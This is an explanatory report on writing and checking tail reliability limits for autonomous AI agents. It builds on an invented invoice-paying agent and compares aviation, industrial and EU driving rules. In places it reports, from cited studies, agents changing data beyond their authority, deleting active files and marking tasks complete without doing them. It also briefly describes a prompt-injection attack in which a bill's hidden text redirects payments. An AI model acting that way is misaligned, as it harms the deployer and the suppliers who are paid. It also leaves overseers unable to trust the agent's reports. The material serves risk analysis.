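# Specifying and verifying tail reliability requirements for autonomous AI agents

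## What is a tail reliability requirement?

A tail reliability requirement sets a limit on how often an automated system's rare, harmful failures may happen, how much damage they may do, or both. The "tail" is the end of the range of outcomes that contains rare events with large losses. Engineers have long written such limits for aircraft and industrial control systems. Organisations that let AI agents pay bills, change databases or run machines without a person approving each step now have a reason to write them too.

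The usual measure of an agent is its average success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. An agent that scores 99% fails one task in a hundred. Its score is the same whether that failure was a misformatted reply or a deleted production database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes standard benchmarks for this, and leaves safety violations out of its overall score because averaging would hide them.

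An agent can also cause harm in a run that counts as a success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 11.4% of all runs they met the goal and also changed data they had no authority to change. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of harmless coding tasks, leading agents averaged over 95.1% task accuracy but finished only 37.0% of tasks without causing unintended harm. Both test sets were designed to find this kind of harm, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

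### The terms, with an example

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machines over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software that builds the model's context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. A requirement has to cover both, because a fault in either can cause a failure such as an incorrect payment.

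The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for what it does. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements, a case cited in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

Take an invented invoice agent that reads suppliers' bills and pays them, 10,000 tasks a day. Its deployer sets three limits:

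| Severity class | Loss from one failure | Limit | What the limit permits at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | under $1,000 | 1 in 100 tasks | 100 a day |
| Serious | $1,000 to $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 a day |
| Severe | over $100,000 | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 in 1,000 days |

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses terms from dependability engineering. A failure is a departure from what the system's specification or its users expect, a fault is its cause, and an error is the wrong internal state in between. Suppose a bug in the scanning software (the fault) drops a decimal point, so the agent's records show $90,000 for a bill of $900.00 (the error). This leads to a failure only if the agent pays the wrong amount before a check catches it.

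Severity is the amount of harm, and a severity class is a band of harm with a written rule for what falls in it. The overpayment of $89,100 is a serious failure by the deployer's rule, even if the supplier would probably have sent the money back. (A deployer could write a rule that subtracts recovered money. It has to choose before the first incident.)

The exposure unit is the denominator of the failure rate. It can be an action, a task, an hour, or a year of the whole fleet's operation. Aviation counts failures per flight hour, and the invoice agent's deployer counts them per task. If the number of invoices doubles, the per-task limit allows twice as many failures a year, whereas a per-year limit would allow no more than before.

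The operating domain is the set of tasks, tools, users and conditions for which the deployer claims the requirement holds. For the invoice agent, it might cover bills from approved suppliers, paid through one bank's interface, but exclude payroll.

The confidence level describes the test rather than the agent. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true failure rate exceeds the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. Suppose the deployer treats one year without a severe failure as a pass. The agent handles 3.65 million invoices in that year, and an agent with twice the permitted rate of severe failures would still pass about 48% of the time, far more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

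### Average, tail and worst case

People often slide between three claims that need quite different evidence. For the invoice agent they would be:

- The agent handles 99% of invoices correctly.
- At most 1 in 10 million invoices leads to a loss over $100,000.
- No invoice, whatever its contents, ever leads to a loss over $100,000.

One severe loss would hardly change the average, but it would disprove the claim about every invoice. The 1-in-10-million limit could still hold, though there would be less reason to believe it. An agent that does well on one claim may also do badly on another. For example, an agent that refuses every payment satisfies the worst-case claim but has an average of zero.

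A tail claim is always relative to a mix of inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a machine-learned component's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities that each input on which it fails will occur in use. Suppose the invoice agent fails seriously on 1 in 100 bills with handwritten corrections and on no others. If such bills are 1% of the flow, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, exactly the limit. If the deployer then buys a company whose suppliers correct all their bills by hand, and the share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though the agent has not changed.

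A worst-case claim is attractive because it has no such dependence. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, formal verification tools can deliver guarantees that hold even in the most extreme scenario, but probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems. However, the sampling used for probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) calls an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain.

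Requiring a model to behave correctly on every input can be much harder to satisfy, even in theory, than requiring it on all but a tiny fraction. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) shows that a classifier built to withstand every small disturbance of its input may need arbitrarily many training examples. For some classes of problem, allowing failures on an arbitrarily small fraction of disturbances reduces the number of examples needed to that of ordinary learning. A deployer can therefore realistically aim for a tail claim about the model's own behaviour. Guarantees that hold in every case are achievable for narrower things outside the model, such as a bank-enforced cap on the size of any single payment.

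### Rare events in a large fleet

A failure that occurs in one task in a million happens about ten times a day in a fleet that does ten million tasks a day. At the same rate, the invoice agent alone, which does 10,000 tasks a day, would fail this way about once every 100 days.

Suppose a software vendor runs copies of the invoice agent for 1,000 customers of the same size. Together they process ten million invoices a day, so the limit on severe failures permits one loss over $100,000 every day, although each customer still expects only one such loss every 1,000 days. Whether the limit is strict enough depends on who is responsible for the losses. A vendor responsible for them would want either a lower failure rate or an annual limit on severe failures across the whole fleet.

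Testing rarely operates on that scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. They write the chance of at least one bad output over n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces one. By this formula, an invoice agent exactly at its limit for severe losses would have a 31% chance of at least one severe loss in a year.

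Each invoice needs its own failure probability p because a language model's output is partly random, so the agent may process the same invoice correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. A failure rate of 1 in a million can mean that every invoice carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one invoice in a million fails every time. In the second case, a supplier who sends that invoice every month causes a failure every month. The deployer can find the invoice responsible and fix the problem only in the second case.

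Reliability figures given in "nines" are also less impressive at scale. Princeton University suggests that autonomous work in critical settings will need three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%). At five nines, a fleet that handles ten million tasks a day still fails on 100 of them, and the figure doesn't measure how severe those failures are.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Agents work in many steps, so small risks add up. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in a task of n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000 and 50 actions, that chance is about 1 in 200. If paying an invoice took 50 actions and any failed action could cause a serious loss, the deployer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 500,000 per action to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 per task. For severe losses, the required rate would be 1 in 500 million per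 action.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation by assuming that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects itself. Agents often violate both assumptions.

The formula underestimates reliability when an agent can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These probabilities are made up, but the model still shows that over a long run, catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

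Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took correction much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model asked for one move, and they sampled answers for that move until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. By their formula, if the model gets a move wrong 1% of the time and the samples err independently, voting with a lead of four would settle on a wrong move only about once in 100 million moves.

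Payment errors, however, are harder to correct than errors in votes taken before a disk moves. The agent may be unable to recover money sent to the wrong account, so for severe failures the pessimistic formula may be close to right. Attempts at recovery can also cause further harm. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation repeated the external effect in 53% of trials, which for the invoice agent would mean paying the same bill twice.

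Shared causes make the formula wrong in a different way, by concentrating failures in fewer tasks. However the failures are related, the chance of at least one in 50 actions cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Independent failures already give almost exactly that figure, so if 1 in 10,000 is the true average over all actions in real use, 0.5% is close to the maximum. If every task with a failure contained ten failed actions, only 0.05% of tasks would be affected, but those tasks would go badly wrong.

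*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked software tasks. Multiplying the pass rates of the single tasks predicted 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4%. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes part of the gap to lenient grading, since the grader skips many intermediate steps, and part to correlated competence, meaning that a model that succeeds on the early parts of a chain tends to succeed on the rest.

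The formula overestimates reliability when the per-action rate comes from short, clean tests. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

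The main risk across a fleet is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several copies or safeguards at once. For example, an average of one serious failure a day over a year could mean 365 failures on the morning after a bank changes its file format and none on any other day. A second copy of the same model, used as a checker, may well misread the new file in the same way.

Tail reliability can be estimated from success rates on tasks of different lengths, rather than from individual steps, but the result depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, each extra nine of reliability cuts the feasible task length to about a tenth. Nine months later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline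 as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the constant rate after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls during a task. He also noted that two curves with similar fits differ twentyfold in the task length at which agents reach 99% success.

Zhao (2026) has since proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show whether the risk falls at all. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Only repeated runs of the same task begin to distinguish the explanations. If the data leave estimates at 99% reliability this uncertain, they cannot support a claim about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

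### Stating a limit and verifying it

Stating a requirement such as "at most 1 in 10 million" is much easier than showing that an agent meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the second task assurance, the process of justifying a claim so that it is rational to believe it. The invoice agent may meet its severe limit although nobody can yet show it. The deployer may also verify all three limits and still have the wrong requirement. Because the limits count only the money lost, an agent that leaks suppliers' bank details could meet every one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the question of whether the requirements would keep people safe as a separate task, which comes before checking the system against them.

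A failure rate also holds only if nobody is choosing inputs to make the agent fail. If an invoice that causes a failure turns up by chance once in ten million, a fraudster who learns what it looks like can send it every day, and the old rate no longer applies. The US government's request for comments on agent security lists attacks and planted backdoors separately from harmful behaviour by models that nobody has compromised. A limit on failure frequency is suited to the last of these. Against an attacker, the deployer has to ask how much damage the agent could do on the worst input someone can construct.

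The invoice agent's inbox can contain both ordinary fraud and attacks on the agent itself. Accounts departments routinely receive fake bills, and a deployer can measure how often they have arrived in the past. If a bill contains hidden text instructing the agent to change the payee's account number, it is an attack on the agent, and last year's count of such bills is little guide to next year's. The deployer has to write down which of the two its limits cover.

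## How do aviation, industry and driving rules limit rare severe failures?

The invoice agent's three limits require worse outcomes to be rarer, a pattern aviation regulators have used since the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how manufacturers of airliners and other large aircraft can comply with the US regulation on system failures. It sorts failure conditions, such as the loss of every cockpit display, into five classes.

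| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
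| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less |

Only the upper end of each band is a limit, so a failure condition rarer than its band also complies. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA can accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and up to twice the limit for major ones. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor conditions.

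The FAA offers these numbers as guidelines, not legal requirements. The regulation uses only verbal terms such as "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA treats meeting the numbers as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough to show compliance.

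### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such hazards should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

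The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft's total risk can exceed it. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. One condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause about nine catastrophes on average. The FAA keeps the numbers because aircraft designed by the whole method, including engineering judgement and backups, have had an acceptable safety record. It does not present them as accident-rate goals.

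A deployer who uses this method has to divide the overall limit in the same way. The invoice agent's limit of 1 in 10 million covers every way of losing more than $100,000 on a task. If the deployer identifies 20 ways and divides the limit equally among them, each has a limit of 1 in 200 million.

### Averaging over flights

To calculate the average probability per flight hour, a manufacturer first estimates the length and profile of an average flight. It then works out the probability of the failure condition on each flight over a relevant period, takes the mean, and divides by the average flight time:

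average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) ÷ (N × T)

Here Pₖ is the probability on flight k, N is the number of flights and T is the average flight time in hours. The probability can differ between otherwise identical flights because some failures stay hidden. If a backup pump breaks and nobody notices until the next inspection, every flight until then depends on the main pump alone.

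In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. One is visible and has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability over a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The other has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so its probability can reach 4 × 10⁻³. Their product is 10⁻⁹ for the flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the limit. The design still fails, because a separate criterion caps the probability of the hidden failure at 10⁻³.

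Averaging over flight hours can also hide risk. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by the length of a five-hour flight gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. For failures confined to one phase of flight, the FAA has manufacturers divide by one hour instead, so a longer flight doesn't make the landing risk look smaller.

Manufacturers also usually have to assume that the aircraft will encounter any specific condition they designed it for, such as landing in very low visibility. They can use a lower probability for some conditions, including severe gusts, if the FAA has published a figure or they have good data of their own. The invoice agent fails seriously on 1 in 100 bills with handwritten corrections and meets its limit only because such bills are rare. Under the aviation convention it would exceed the limit, because the deployer would have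 to use the 1 in 100 rate, which is 100 times the limit. This stricter figure has the advantage of staying correct when the share of such bills rises.

### No catastrophe from a single failure

The US regulation also requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers have to assume that any one component or connection can fail on any flight, and design the aircraft to survive it. A valve that fails once in a trillion hours would still need a backup if its failure alone could bring the aircraft down. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule them out, but it does not accept probability calculations as grounds for that judgement.

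The two requirements protect against different mistakes. If an engineer underestimates a failure rate by a factor of a thousand, the design may pass the numerical test, but the aircraft still has its backup.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail along with the thing it backs up. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two pumps share a power supply, or two computers share a design error, their failures count as one. By this standard, a second copy of the invoice agent's model that checks payments would not count as a backup until the deployer had shown that the two copies do not misread the same invoices.

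This approach is called fail-safe design. The FAA lists 11 techniques for it, including redundancy, isolation between systems, warnings to the crew, and design features that limit the damage from a failure. It notes that one technique is seldom enough.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

Industrial plants often separate the equipment that runs a process from the equipment that makes it safe. A controller keeps a boiler at the right pressure, for example, and an independent shut-off valve closes if the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets targets for such safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands in its 2010 edition are:

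| Level | Used at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Used more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

People often quote a number from one column with the other column's unit, which makes it wrong by a factor of about 10,000. The columns agree for a function that the plant needs once a year, because a year has about 10,000 hours. For example, if a shut-off valve is needed once a year and fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, it fails when needed about once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

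The choice of unit can make a limit look much stricter than it is. At 10,000 tasks a day, the invoice agent's severe limit of 1 in 10 million tasks permits one severe failure every 24,000 hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is about four times the rate that the weakest per-hour SIL allows, even though the per-task figure looks close to the aviation figures. A loss of money may not justify the limits that engineers set for explosions, but the deployer should know how strict its own limit is.

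Under IEC 61508, a plant's owner also may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the ordinary controller, however well it has performed, unless the controller itself meets the standard's requirements for safety functions. Any stricter target has to be met with separate protection, such as a valve. If the controller is replaced in this comparison by an agent that pays invoices, a payment limit at the bank is the separate protection.

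### Deaths per hour in the EU's driving rules

Rules for automated driving can define acceptable risk by harm to people, whichever part of the system causes it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, but a footnote in Annex II suggests that "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation" could be considered for bringing such systems to market.

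The figure is therefore not mandatory, even though it appears in a binding regulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the footnote "merely one example" and confirms that a manufacturer may use another measure, even a qualitative one, if it can justify the comparison with human driving. The guidance is also voluntary.

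At the EU figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day would kill about four people a year. The EU figure covers all deaths in crashes, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ covers one failure condition, which might kill everyone on board, so the EU figure is not a hundred times laxer. A deployer who copies either number into a requirement for an agent must also copy its unit.

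Crash records are also a weak basis for a limit. Ciuffo and colleagues note that an EU-wide average over buses, trucks and cars may not suit a particular service. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and an automated shuttle with buses. The records do not separate competent, careful drivers from the rest, and data on the most severe crashes are scarce. Manufacturers can compensate by setting a stricter threshold. According to the guidance, tightening the threshold over time may also be good practice, since the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by human drivers.

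The regulation adds fixed scenarios to this statistical comparison. On urban and rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A manufacturer cannot offset a failure in one of these scenarios with a good average elsewhere.

In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation but left the footnote unchanged. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must "avoid all collisions" with road users and obstacles in its path. This is a worst-case requirement, and the low speed makes it far easier to meet than on a motorway. The evidence that a car meets it is still a set of tests, which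 include placing the smallest object the car must detect in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. A car could pass all of these tests and still hit something in a kind of location they don't cover.

The same amendment describes a limit on exposure. Since 2022, the EU has let manufacturers skip certain approval rules for driverless vehicles only if they register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The Commission wrote the parking requirements so that it could lift this cap for valet parking first. A deployer can similarly limit the number of tasks an agent performs until there is enough evidence to allow more.

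The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that the rules were adopted on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. A related proposal, *ADS* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after release. Its summary emphasizes this process and gives no numerical limit.

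### Why aviation software has no failure rate

Mechanical parts wear out, and engineers can count how many fail per million hours. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever inputs trigger a programming error that has been there from the first day. To find every such error by testing, engineers would have to try every state of the system. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

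The FAA's alternative is development assurance, a process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous the process must be. For software, the FAA recognises DO-178C (2011), the current version of a standard from the aviation body RTCA. It has five levels, which match the five severity classes. Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, has 71 objectives, while level D, for minor failures, has 26. At level A, for example, developers must show through tests that each condition in a decision in the code can change the decision's outcome on its own.

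Meeting level A does not allow a manufacturer to assign the software a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or any other rate, in its safety calculations. RTCA's committees considered methods for estimating the probability of errors in finished software but did not trust the results enough to use them. Under IEC 61508, engineers similarly calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, while the integrity level determines which development techniques they use for software.

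This is a judgement about evidence, because software does have a failure rate for a given mix of inputs, even if nobody can measure it down to 10⁻⁹. The weakness of the approach is that nobody knows how much each objective reduces that rate. The main support for the approach is the service record of the aircraft that use it.

This approach works poorly for learned systems. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and check that the code does nothing else. Nobody can trace "never pay the same bill twice" to particular numbers among the billions in a language model. Testing every branch of the code also helps little, because nearly the same code runs on every input and the learned numbers determine the result. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in any function above SIL 1.

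The approach still works for the agent's harness, the ordinary software around the model. A developer can trace the rule against double payment to a few lines of code that compare each new payment with past ones. For the model itself, the deployer depends much more on measurement, because it lacks the process evidence that lets aviation do without a failure rate.

### What carries over to agents

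Severity classes and inverse limits carry over well because they apply to outcomes, whatever the cause. The FAA notes that a very complex system can still have few ways to go wrong. A system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, can give false alerts, give misleading information, or lose the ability to predict. The invoice agent can also go wrong in only a few ways: it can pay the wrong amount, pay the wrong account, pay twice, fail to pay, or disclose data. No such list exists for an agent with unrestricted access to a company's computers, so the aviation method is easier to apply when the deployer gives the agent fewer tools.

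Limits that count each task separately can also miss severe losses made up of many small ones. The FAA warns that several minor or major failure conditions can add up to a hazardous one. If one software fault makes the invoice agent pay each of 200 $900 bills twice, each loss is minor, but together they come to $180,000. Anyone who writes severity tiers for an agent has to decide whether to count this as 200 minor failures or one severe failure.

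Aviation's calculations carry over less well to AI agents because they assume mature components, whose failure rate is roughly constant after early defects are gone and before wear begins. A model vendor may replace the model several times a year, and a deployer may rewrite the model's instructions at any time. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA expects it to at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. A deployer that followed this practice would have to review its evidence after every model update.

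Agents also lack the service history that supports many aviation claims. The FAA accepts the record of a similar system if the manufacturer identifies the differences and explains why the record still applies. For the two worst classes of failure, it expects close similarity in design and use. Showing this for a complex system typically requires access to all the earlier system's design data, which a deployer that rents a model from a vendor does not have. For new systems without enough data, the FAA has manufacturers build in extra margin, which they can reduce as service data accumulate. The invoice agent's deployer could likewise start with a low payment cap and raise it as operating evidence accumulates.

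In some ways an agent resembles a pilot more than a component, since it interprets a situation and chooses what to do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. It lets manufacturers rely on the crew to correct a failure if the warning is clear, the workload is reasonable and the task needs no exceptional skill. That trust is based on training, licensing and long experience of how people make mistakes, and little of this exists for agents. But a deployer can run an agent through the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a pilot.

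The FAA exempts failures of escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability limits because this equipment matters in so many different kinds of evacuation that the agency could not define scenarios for a calculation. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. The invoice agent's deployer could similarly address losses over $100,000 by having the bank refuse any single payment above that amount, which requires no estimate of how often the model will be wrong.

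## How can a deployer write tiered requirements for an agent?

No regulator has written a table of severity classes and limits for AI agents in general, as aviation regulators have for manufacturers, so the invoice agent's deployer has to write its own. The deployer lists the harms the agent could cause, sorts them into classes, chooses an exposure unit and sets a limit for each class. It then specifies the operating domain and the confidence level, and names someone to accept the remaining risk.

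### Listing and sorting the harms

A deployer can start with the agent's tools, because they determine what it can do wrong. Examples from other agents help to fill gaps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes one agent that deletes active files because their names match "old" and another that marks a task complete without doing it. The invoice agent could similarly archive an unpaid bill as a duplicate or record a payment that it never sent.

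The list should also include broken rules that happen to cause no loss. Rabanser and colleagues count any breach of a constraint, such as skipping an identity check, whether or not harm follows. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's account number without verifying the request, nobody loses money when the request is genuine, but the same behaviour would send money to a thief if the request were fraudulent. The deployer therefore classes such harmless breaches as minor failures.

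To sort harms into classes, a deployer needs a written rule that two people would apply the same way. Syed and colleagues rate severity by the scope of the harm, whether someone can reverse it, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could have detected the problem beforehand. Scope and reversibility describe the harm itself, while autonomy and detectability affect how likely it is. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, puts the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm under probability. A deployer that counts detectability under both severity and probability would credit itself twice for the same check.

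Different kinds of harm also need a common scale. The deployer can write a separate rule for each kind of harm and assign each incident to the most severe class that any rule gives it. This avoids converting everything to dollars, which would mean putting a price on an injury, but it still implies a trade-off. If leaking 101 suppliers' bank details is in the same class as losing $100,001, the deployer has decided that the two should be equally rare.

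Syed and colleagues also sort deployments into four tiers, from "critical" (healthcare, infrastructure) to "low" (drafts that a person reviews). The tiers help a company decide which agents need the most scrutiny, but they classify uses rather than failures, so they don't determine how bad a particular failure is. For example, managing financial accounts is in the second tier, where harm is significant but recoverable, yet money sent to a fraudster may be gone within the hour.

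### Choosing the unit and the limits

The exposure unit should grow with the opportunities for harm, and the agent should not be able to inflate it. An agent can inflate a count of its own actions. Syed and colleagues, for example, list a failure in which a loop makes 10,000 unintended calls to another program. Counting per action adds 10,000 to the denominator and makes the agent look safer. Invoices arrive from outside, so the agent can't create more of them. For an agent that watches a server all day and has no separate tasks, hours of operation would work better.

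A deployer can work out each limit from what it could tolerate in a year:

limit per task = tolerable failures per year ÷ tasks per year

The invoice agent's deployer decided it could tolerate one severe loss in 1,000 days, or 0.365 a year. The agent handles 3.65 million tasks a year, so the limit is one severe loss per 10 million tasks. The deployer has to repeat the calculation if the task volume grows.

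Choosing the tolerable number takes judgement, but established methods can inform it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one that assesses risk-bearing capacity, which is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. The paper also gives an example of a limit with two thresholds, from the UK nuclear industry. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

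Two thresholds work well for agents, because a single limit gives a deployer no reason to improve an agent that already meets it. The invoice agent's deployer could set 1 in 10 million as the highest rate of severe failures it will accept, and keep paying for reasonable improvements until the rate falls to 1 in a billion.

### The invoice agent's requirement in full

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Bills from approved suppliers, paid through one bank's interface; no payroll; at most 10,000 a day; handwritten corrections on at most 1% |
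| Exposure unit | One invoice, from arrival to payment or referral |
| Minor: at most 1 in 100 tasks | Loss under $1,000, or a broken rule with no loss |
| Serious: at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | Loss of $1,000 to $100,000, or disclosure of up to 100 suppliers' bank details |
| Severe: at most 1 in 10 million tasks | Loss over $100,000, disclosure of more than 100 suppliers' bank details, or any injury |
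| Size of a loss | The full amount, with no deduction for money recovered later |
| Repeated losses | Each loss counts in its own class; the total from one cause counts as one further failure |
| Confidence level | 95% for each limit |
| Fraud and attacks | The limits cover ordinary fake bills; bills with hidden instructions to the agent need a separate limit on damage |
| Referrals | The agent passes at most 5% of bills to a clerk |
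| Changes | A new model, new instructions or a new bank interface suspends the claim until a review |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | Chief financial officer for minor and serious failures, board for severe ones |

Without the limit on referrals, the agent could meet every other limit by refusing to pay anything. Under the rule on repeated losses, 200 double payments of $900 count as one severe failure of $180,000 as well as 200 minor ones. This gives the deployer a reason to find faults early, since even a $10 error becomes a severe failure once it has happened 10,001 times.

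The agent meets its limit on serious failures only while handwritten corrections stay rare. Once their share passes 1%, the deployer has to withdraw the claim that the agent meets this limit, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Whoever accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to stop the agent. That person can accept losses on the company's behalf, but it is much less clear that they can accept the exposure of suppliers' bank details on the suppliers' behalf. The deployer could at least tell suppliers what limits it has set.

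### Should the deployer accept these limits?

A rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds strict. The yearly totals are less comfortable:

| Class | Failures a year at the limit | Most they could cost in a year | Cost at an assumed typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 36,500 | $36.5 million | $1.8 million ($50 each) |
| Serious | 365 | $36.5 million | $1.8 million ($5,000 each) |
| Severe | one in about 2.7 years | no ceiling | $0.2 million ($500,000 each) |

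An agent could therefore meet the minor and serious limits while losing up to $73 million a year. With the typical losses assumed here, the total is about $3.8 million, or $1.05 per invoice. The deployer can't tell from the tiers alone which of these figures to expect, because a loss of $1,001 and a loss of $100,000 count the same.

Over five years, an agent exactly at the limit for the severe class has about an 84% chance of at least one severe loss, and the requirement doesn't restrict how large that loss can be. It therefore doesn't protect a company that could absorb a loss of $200,000 but not one of $20 million.

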